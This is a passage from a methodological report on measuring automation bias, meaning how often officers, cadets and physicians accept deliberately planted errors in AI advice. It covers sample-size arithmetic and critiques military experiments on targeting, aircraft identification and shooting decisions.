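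A control group also shows how much the aid helps when it works. Skitka's students faced 100 events, and the computer handled 88 of them properly. On those 88, students with the computer responded correctly to 83.0 on average and those without it to 71.9. On the 12 events where the computer failed, students with it gave about six fewer correct responses than those without it. Over all 100 events, they still averaged 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Assuming that students would have behaved the same way at other failure rates, the computer would have stopped improving the overall average once it failed on about one event in five.

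A small error in the report shows why researchers should publish counts. Its discussion section gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 per cent, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six means 59 per cent accuracy. The 65 per cent is probably the share of wrong recommendations that the students followed (3.92 out of six).

In a staff experiment, the control group needs the same packet, deadline and kind of officer as the group that edits a draft. It also needs a product to sign, such as a blank estimate to fill in. Officers who fill in a blank form may run out of time when those who edit a draft would not, so raters should record unfinished entries separately from wrong ones.

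### Asking for a judgement before the advice

A control group gives the average for unaided officers but can't show what a particular officer would have decided without the AI. To find that out, the experimenter has to ask for her decision before she sees the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with more than one step, such as a judgement before the advice and another after it. Four showed the advice immediately, so at least two did both.

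Suppose 40 officers each calculate B Company's fuel requirement, then see the AI's figure of 8,000 litres and give a final answer. Sixteen of them settle on 8,000, so the acceptance rate is 40 per cent. Their first answers show that nine had correctly calculated 24,000, five had made a different mistake, and two had already arrived at 8,000 by themselves. The AI turned a right answer into a wrong one only for the first nine. If 30 officers had the right answer at first, 30 per cent of them gave it up.

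The same procedure can measure under-reliance. When the AI's figure is right and the officer's first answer is wrong, the experimenter counts how often the officer switches to the AI's figure.

Asking officers for their own answer before showing them the AI's also changes the task, because an officer who has already written down 24,000 only has to compare two numbers. The experiment then measures whether officers abandon their own answer when the AI disagrees, not whether they would have done the calculation unprompted. An officer who has committed to a wrong answer may also stick to it when the AI is correct.

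To measure the effect of asking for an initial answer, the experimenters can randomly assign half the officers to answer before seeing the advice and show the rest the advice at once. If 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second accept the false figure, answering first lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points. This result would be useful in itself because a headquarters could require officers to answer first, though doing so would take time.

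Showing the advice immediately and using a separate control group works better for an experiment on how officers use a finished estimate. Asking officers for their own judgment first suits experiments on persuasion, which test what happens when the officer and the AI disagree.

### How many officers, how many errors

Suppose 16 of 40 officers accept a single planted error. The acceptance rate in this sample is 40 per cent, but another 40 officers from the same course might have given 30 or 50. With p for the rate, n for the number of officers and 1.96 for z, the Wilson method puts the ends of the 95 per cent interval at:

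[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The range here is about 26 to 55 per cent. A commander who hears only "40 per cent" will think the result is more precise than it is.

Comparing two groups takes more people. Suppose the acceptance rate is really 40 per cent without a checklist and 20 per cent with one. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs roughly:

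n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

The experiment needs about 80 officers per group, or 160 in total, each of whom sees one error. If the checklist lowers acceptance only to 30 per cent, each group needs about 350.

Showing that a remedy works better in one setting than in another is harder still. Suppose a checklist raises detection from 40 to 70 per cent when the AI makes many errors, but only from 40 to 45 per cent when it makes few. To confirm that the two improvements differ, the experimenters would need four groups of about 118 officers each. With a few dozen officers, they can look for a difference but shouldn't expect to confirm it.

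Planting more errors per officer helps, though less than the number of results suggests. Six errors each for 40 officers produce 240 results. But a careful officer tends to catch most of her errors and a hurried one tends to miss most of hers, so a second result from the same person is partly a repeat of the first. If the correlation between two results from the same officer is 0.3, the experimenters have to divide the total by the "design effect":

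1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5

The 240 results therefore carry about as much information as 96 independent ones. For an acceptance rate of 40 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with six if all 240 results were treated as independent.

Doubling the errors to 12 per officer produces 480 results but raises the equivalent number of independent results only to about 112. Doubling the officers to 80 raises it to 192. With 40 officers, the equivalent number cannot exceed 40 / 0.3, or about 133, however many errors each officer faces. If the correlation is 0.3, giving each officer six errors would reduce the number of officers needed in the checklist experiment from 80 per group to about 34. The original 240 results would be worth 160 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, but only 69 at 0.5. The experimenters can estimate the correlation from a pilot, but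 a small pilot will estimate it badly, so it is wise to plan for a high value.

This arithmetic works only if the six errors are interchangeable, which they aren't if the first one makes officers more alert. Extra errors also don't help a study of first failures. If officers work in teams and talk to each other, the experimenters also have to count teams rather than people, as they would with the crews in the checklist simulation.

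### Variation between errors

Detection rates vary between errors as well as between officers. Suppose an experiment uses six errors, and 90, 80, 60, 50, 30 and 20 per cent of officers catch them respectively, an average of 55 per cent. With thousands of officers, the experimenters would know that average almost exactly for these six errors. They would still know little about other errors of the same general kind, because six is a small sample and the rates differ so much. If the six are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the average detection rate across all such errors runs from about 26 to 84 per cent.

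The experimenters can narrow that interval by using more errors, but not by recruiting more officers. They might write 24 errors and give each officer a different six, so that each error goes to a quarter of the sample. If the new errors vary as much as the old ones, the margin shrinks from about 29 percentage points to about 12. The experimenters have to write, check and pilot more errors, but each officer's workload stays the same.

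Chen and colleagues faced the same problem in a more extreme form. Their 4,551 judgments came from only 19 restaurant tasks, with each model judging every version of a task three times. They therefore grouped the results by task when they calculated the uncertainty of their findings. Treating all 4,551 judgments as independent would have made the findings look far more precise than they were.

The usual way to handle both kinds of variation is a mixed-effects model. In a checklist experiment, it could take this form:

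log odds of detection = average + effect of checklist + officer's carefulness + easiness of the error

The model estimates how much detection varies between officers and between errors, and includes both in the uncertainty about the checklist's effect. If the checklist might help with some errors more than others, the experimenters should let its effect vary by error too. Otherwise, a large benefit on two fuel errors could be mistaken for a general one. With only six errors, even this model can't estimate the variation between them well, and readers may learn more from a plain list of each error's detection rate with and without the checklist.

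The difficulty of the planted errors affects comparisons between groups less than it affects a single detection rate. If both groups face the same six errors, a hard error lowers both averages, so much of its effect cancels out.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software testers use planted errors for another purpose, called error seeding, which is to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Suppose a tester plants 10 faults and the reviewers find eight of them, along with 12 faults that nobody planted. Since the reviewers found 80 per cent of the planted faults, they probably found about 80 per cent of the natural ones too. The estimated total is then 12 / 0.8 = 15 natural faults, three of them unfound.

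A headquarters could do the same with a long AI estimate in a trial. Experts would first have to confirm that the 12 unplanted errors were real, because false challenges would inflate the total. The headquarters would also have to remove the planted errors before anyone used the document.

The estimate of 15 is very uncertain because only 10 errors were planted. Detecting eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 49 to 94 per cent, so the number of natural errors could be from about 13 to 24.

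The method also assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, which the experimenters may have no good way to confirm. If the reviewers find 80 per cent of the planted errors but only 40 per cent of 30 natural ones, 18 natural errors remain, but the method would estimate only 3, which is a dangerous underestimate.

Two reviewers can produce a similar estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds 10 natural errors, the other finds 12, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 10, or 80 per cent. If her 12 are also 80 per cent of all the errors, they again suggest a total of 15. This method doesn't depend on whether planted errors resemble natural ones, but it does assume that the reviewers miss errors independently. Reviewers usually tend to miss the same errors, so the estimate tends to be too low. If the two methods give very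 different totals, the experimenters should trust neither and have someone check every claim.

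## What experiments on military tasks have found

Few experiments have given people wrong AI advice during a military task and recorded how they responded. These experiments use short tasks, such as choosing a target, identifying an aircraft or deciding whether to shoot. Participants see one recommendation or label at a time, whereas an officer checking a supply estimate has 40 claims to compare against a packet. The share of wrong advice ranges from a fifth to a half across experiments, which makes their results hard to compare.

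### Recommendations and lists in a targeting simulation

In an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), 18 participants fought a simulated land battle. A map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. With help from an automated aid, participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes four versions of a decision aid. One listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. The other three recommended pairings. One ranked every pairing, one gave the best three and one gave only the best. The aid's advice was right 80 per cent of the time at one setting and 60 per cent at the other.

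Correct advice made decisions more accurate, especially when the aid gave only the best pairing, and it also saved time. But accuracy fell from 89 per cent without an aid to 70 per cent when the advice was wrong. Because the researchers measured unaided performance, we can attribute about 19 percentage points of the 30 per cent error rate under wrong advice to the aid. Accuracy recovered after the first failure, so the damage depended partly on how much wrong advice a participant had already met.

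Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the drop occurred with all three versions that made recommendations but not with the plain list. It was also larger when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent. This fits the results from engine alarms, where people caught fewer of the alarm's misses when the alarm was more reliable.

The 60 per cent setting probably makes the aid useless on average. If wrong advice always cut accuracy to 70 per cent and correct advice made everyone perfect, participants would average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 per cent, slightly less than they managed alone. With an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, they could reach 94 per cent. The 80 per cent setting is therefore more relevant to a headquarters, although a tool that is wrong one time in five is still poor.

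An older experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared information with recommendations in an air-defence task where participants identified and engaged targets. An imperfect aid reported a target's status to some participants and recommended an identification to others. It did more harm when it gave recommendations. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people who get only information still have to weigh the options themselves, and that a list doesn't hide the raw data from them.

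This also helps to reconcile Rovira's results with the space-capsule experiments, in which how much the aid did made no significant difference. All three capsule aids named a fault, so they resembled Rovira's recommending versions, and Rovira also found little difference among those. Rovira did find a difference between recommending and listing, but the capsule experiments didn't test a list.

False information in a staff estimate can do harm even when the AI doesn't recommend anything. Rovira's participants had the map in front of them, so they could notice if something on the list looked wrong. An officer who reads that B Company is in grid square 4571 has nothing to check that against unless she opens the situation report. If the location is false and she uses it to plan the convoy herself, she will weigh the options as the theory recommends and still send the fuel to the wrong place.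 To test the idea on staff work, experimenters could plant the same false location in two estimates, one that only lists the facts and one that also recommends a route, and make the situation report equally easy to open in both.

### Aircraft identification at West Point

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues is larger and tests future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier and five harder rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of the features hidden. After each first answer, they usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

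Kahn and colleagues tested nine conditions, four with different kinds of accurate advice, four with different kinds of inaccurate advice, and one with no advice. They sensibly scored reliance on the AI only in the easier rounds, because in some harder ones a crucial feature was completely hidden and nobody could have verified the advice.

The paper gives two quite different rates for following wrong AI advice, and both are correct. The last row of this table adds a rough estimate of a third rate.

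| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Times people switched to a wrong AI answer** | 20 | 143 |
| **Share of all scored trials** | 3.9% of 516 | 9.0% of 1,592 |
| **Modelled share of trials with wrong advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Estimated share of trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer** | About 10% | About 35% |

The first pair of percentages includes trials in which the AI was right. The paper's 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 expected if every easier trial with AI advice was counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of conditions). The advice was wrong about half the time, so it misled cadets in 20 of about 258 trials, or 7.8 per cent. The same calculation gives 18.0 per cent for civilians. These rates are almost the same as the modelled ones, which come from 870 trials with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions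 of AI. Wrong identifications therefore misled cadets about 8 per cent of the time, rather than the 4 per cent given in the first pair.

Even that rate understates how persuasive the advice was. A cadet whose first answer was wrong couldn't switch to the wrong answer, so the trial counts as one where she didn't follow the AI. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, about 199 of the cadets' trials with wrong advice and 414 of the civilians' began with a right answer. Cadets then switched to the wrong answer in about 10 per cent of those trials, and civilians in about 35 per cent. These figures are approximate, because first answers were probably somewhat less accurate in the scored rounds, which had a time limit and partly hidden aircraft. But they suggest that the gap between the groups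 is wider than the published percentages show.

### Rejecting advice that is wrong half the time

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of scored trials, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good. They conclude that people discount correct advice more often than they accept incorrect advice.

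Again the denominator includes both right and wrong advice. The cadets' 44.4 per cent is 229 out of 516 trials, but the advice was correct in only about 258 of those trials. Taken literally, the figure means that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe, because they got most practice aircraft right and so must often have agreed with the AI before they saw its answer.

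The scoring rule probably explains this. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one seems to have counted as rejecting the advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but counting agreement as rejection seems to be a bigger problem. A fair measure of under-reliance would use only trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

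Rejecting this AI was also probably not a mistake. There were two possible answers and the AI was wrong half the time, so its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have lowered her score to 50 per cent by always following the AI. The best policy was to ignore the advice and look at the tail, but participants couldn't know this because they got no feedback in the scored rounds and the descriptions of the AI didn't mention its error rate.

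Those descriptions also weaken Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that cadets' trust is better calibrated than civilians'. Half of the advice came from an aid that had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", and the other half from one that was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the first aid and 4.6 per cent with the second, whereas civilians hardly distinguished between them. The conclusion rests on this difference, but both aids were wrong equally often. Paying attention to testing was sensible and would usually help cadets in a headquarters, but in the experiment it led them to put more trust in an aid that was no more accurate than a coin toss.

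### Cadets in 2025 and civilians in 2022

The civilians in the comparison had done the experiment in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much, because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. The civilians had probably never used a chatbot, whereas students in 2025 had probably seen one make things up.

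In the larger survey, about 20 per cent of people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent of those in the middle and 16 per cent of those with the most. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a pattern in automation bias, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. It therefore measures openness to AI advice, and an expert who ignored good advice would appear less prone to bias.

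Differences in attention may account for some of the gap between cadets and civilians. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing. Someone who clicked at random would start with the right answer half the time and then switch to the wrong one in half of those cases, and so would seem to follow 25 per cent of the wrong advice. A modest number of bored respondents could therefore account for several percentage points of the civilians' 18 per cent without any of them trusting an AI. The cadets were also volunteers, and received only a little course credit, but they had better reasons to care about identifying an enemy aircraft.

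Participants in the condition without advice weren't allowed to revise their answers, so we don't know how often people would have changed their minds without advice. The condition with advice from a human analyst is a partial substitute for that baseline. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, and for civilians the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of 14 and 23 per cent, so the exact levels are uncertain.) Neither group seems to have treated the AI very differently from the human analyst, which suggests that much of what the experiment measured was readiness to take advice from anyone.

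The cadets still followed less wrong advice after the adjustment for practice scores, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that cadets at one academy are hard to mislead on a simple visual task, but much weaker evidence about why. The experiment didn't train anyone, so its design can't fully support the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military today.

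Participants saw a one-line identification without reasoning or citations, although Defense One also describes the aid as a chatbot. They always answered before the advice arrived, so the experiment does not show whether they would have looked at the aircraft as carefully if the AI had answered first. The design also excludes omission errors, because a cadet who received no advice had no second decision to make.

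### Wrong labels in Australian shooting scenarios

Australian researchers tested military cadets with deliberately wrong AI output the year before Kahn and colleagues' study, which they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed video clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. The cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and showed a stranger with a rifle or a camera, or with a gun or a phone. The cadets could shoot or hold fire, but the rules allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

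A third of the clips had correct labels imitating those of a commercial image-recognition system, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. Each cadet saw 12 clips. The first 54 cadets showed no effect of the labels, so the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for the other 27, in case the weapons had been too easy to see. The table shows how often cadets made the right decision.

| | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
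|---|---|---|
| **Correct label** | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| **Wrong label** | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| **No label** | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The paper attributes these figures to one of its two series of clips, but they almost certainly cover both, because they average 77.6 and 69.4 per cent, its overall scores for the two series together. If so, each figure for clear footage is based on about 216 decisions and each figure for blurred footage on about 108. The difference in scores between correct and wrong labels then has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way for clear footage and 12 for blurred. The labels evidently had no dramatic effect, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points.

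The paper concludes that vision AI makes little difference in straightforward situations where people trust their own eyes. The cadets did trust their eyes, but the situations were less straightforward than that. In the first series, the camera had an unusual shape. In the researchers' model, cadets who saw clear footage of a wrongly labelled person in military clothing had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the person held the rifle, but 32 per cent if the person held the camera, which means they shot the photographer about two times out of three.

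This contradicts the paper's claim that the cadets hesitated to shoot. The paper says that, in clear footage, they were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. Those figures make sense only if they mean that 96.1 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot. For the overall score to be 77.6 per cent, the cadets must then have held fire in about 32 per cent of clips, although half of the clips called for it. They were therefore right about 94 per cent of the time when they should have fired, but only about 61 per cent when they should have held fire.

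The cadets therefore made many errors that a good label could have corrected, and in the camera clips even this unreliable AI could have helped. A cadet who followed a label that identified the object would have been right half the time, compared with a third of the time for one who relied on her eyes. Most of the cadets were still sure that they had decided correctly, even when they hadn't.

The briefing probably encouraged cadets to disregard the labels. It told them that some clips would be labelled correctly and others incorrectly, which comes close to disclosing the planted errors. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that this warning led some cadets to ignore the labels entirely. Many cadets also reported that they stopped trusting the AI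 once they had spotted its first mistake. Half of the labels were wrong, so they would have spotted one early. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose making the labels 80 per cent reliable in future experiments, which would be a better test of a tool that somebody might field.

Cadets were poor judges of how the labels affected them. With blurred footage, they said that a wrong label had harmed their decision in 45.2 per cent of cases, yet they did no worse with wrong labels than with correct ones. They may have meant that a contradictory label annoyed them or slowed them down. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire would still have reported harm that the decisions don't show.

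These results are hard to generalise to written estimates, because the evidence was in the same picture as the label and cadets only had to look. Several complained that the clips gave them too much time. When the evidence for a written estimate is in an annex, an officer has to find it before she can check the estimate, even if she trusts her own judgement.

### Strike approvals without a known error

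*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is by far the largest of the military studies. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the AI or human officers.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants were given more detailed information about the intelligence. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the results as strong evidence of algorithmic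 aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias.

Neither the abstract nor University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which sets out the project plan, mentions a recommendation known to be wrong. The experiments compare two sources of intelligence, which doesn't require knowing which recommendations are correct. Without that knowledge, however, a lower approval rate can't be counted as an error.

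Suppose participants approve 70 of 100 strikes when the intelligence comes from officers and 55 when it comes from the AI. If every target is a correctly identified enemy position, the AI group rejected 15 more valid strikes, which is under-reliance. If the 15 extra rejections were all of family homes misidentified as enemy positions, the AI group prevented 15 mistaken strikes. The approval rates are the same in both cases. Both groups may also have approved far too many strikes, and the AI group may only have been less careless.

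The experiments provide evidence against the common fear that soldiers will defer to a machine more than to a human colleague. Shereshevsky goes further and writes that they found no evidence of automation bias, although he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. But someone can approve fewer strikes when an AI recommends them than when a human does, and still approve them without checking anything.

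The effect of extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluations of the AI's recommendations. That may well be right if participants could use the detail to check the target, but detail can also reassure people who don't check it, as citations seem to do for readers of chatbot answers. Higher approval would be an improvement for valid targets but dangerous for invalid ones.

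Experimenters could distinguish between these explanations by planting errors. Half of the participants could see a strike with consistent intelligence. The other half could see the same strike with one line changed so that, for example, the phone that led the AI to the building had changed hands the day before. Experimenters would then compare how much the added detail raised approval of the sound strike and of the unsound one. The best place for the error would be in the identification of the target. Reasonable officers can disagree about how many civilian deaths a military advantage justifies, so an error in that judgement would be much harder to score.

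### Physicians and staff officers

Most of these tasks involve a picture, a map or a single decision. The closest test of professionals reading longer AI-written advice comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, physicians offered flawed ChatGPT advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning despite their training in AI.

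This result is more worrying than the one from West Point, because the physicians were qualified and working in their own field, and had the kind of AI education that might explain the cadets' good performance. They also read an argument for a diagnosis instead of a one-word label. But the two trials differ in too many respects to show which of these factors mattered, and the physicians might have done as well as the cadets if they had been required to write down their own diagnosis before opening ChatGPT.

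The physicians' scores probably understate the harm to those who read the errors, since not everyone consulted ChatGPT and half of the flawed-advice group's six cases came with advice containing no planted errors. If a flawed answer lowered each reader's score on a case by 40 points, and the 70 per cent who used ChatGPT consulted it on every case, the group's average over all six cases would fall by 0.7 × 0.5 × 40 = 14 points. Experimenters can reduce this dilution by reporting the three cases with flawed advice separately.

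The other group received error-free advice, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice but not whether it is worse than no advice. Rovira's experiment allowed a comparison with no advice because it included unaided performance. The physicians' overall scores also don't give an acceptance rate, because a physician could lose marks either by adopting the false claim or by becoming confused and reaching a wrong diagnosis that nobody had suggested.

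None of these experiments tested staff officers on a long AI-written document with known errors. The Air Force's DASH exercises had the closest setting, since military personnel used AI-generated courses of action, but the flaws in those plans were not planted and the exercises did not mainly study how participants handled them. Surveys of military attitudes are no substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. An officer can sincerely hold such views and still approve a document that contains a wrong figure.

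Kahn and colleagues call for experiments on non-commissioned officers, members of other services, and mid- and late-career officers. It isn't obvious whether more experienced people would catch more of the planted errors. A major with 12 years in logistics may notice at once that a fuel figure is too low, which a cadet could not. But she may also have approved hundreds of sound estimates and so check new ones less carefully. Radiologists with long experience did very badly when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.
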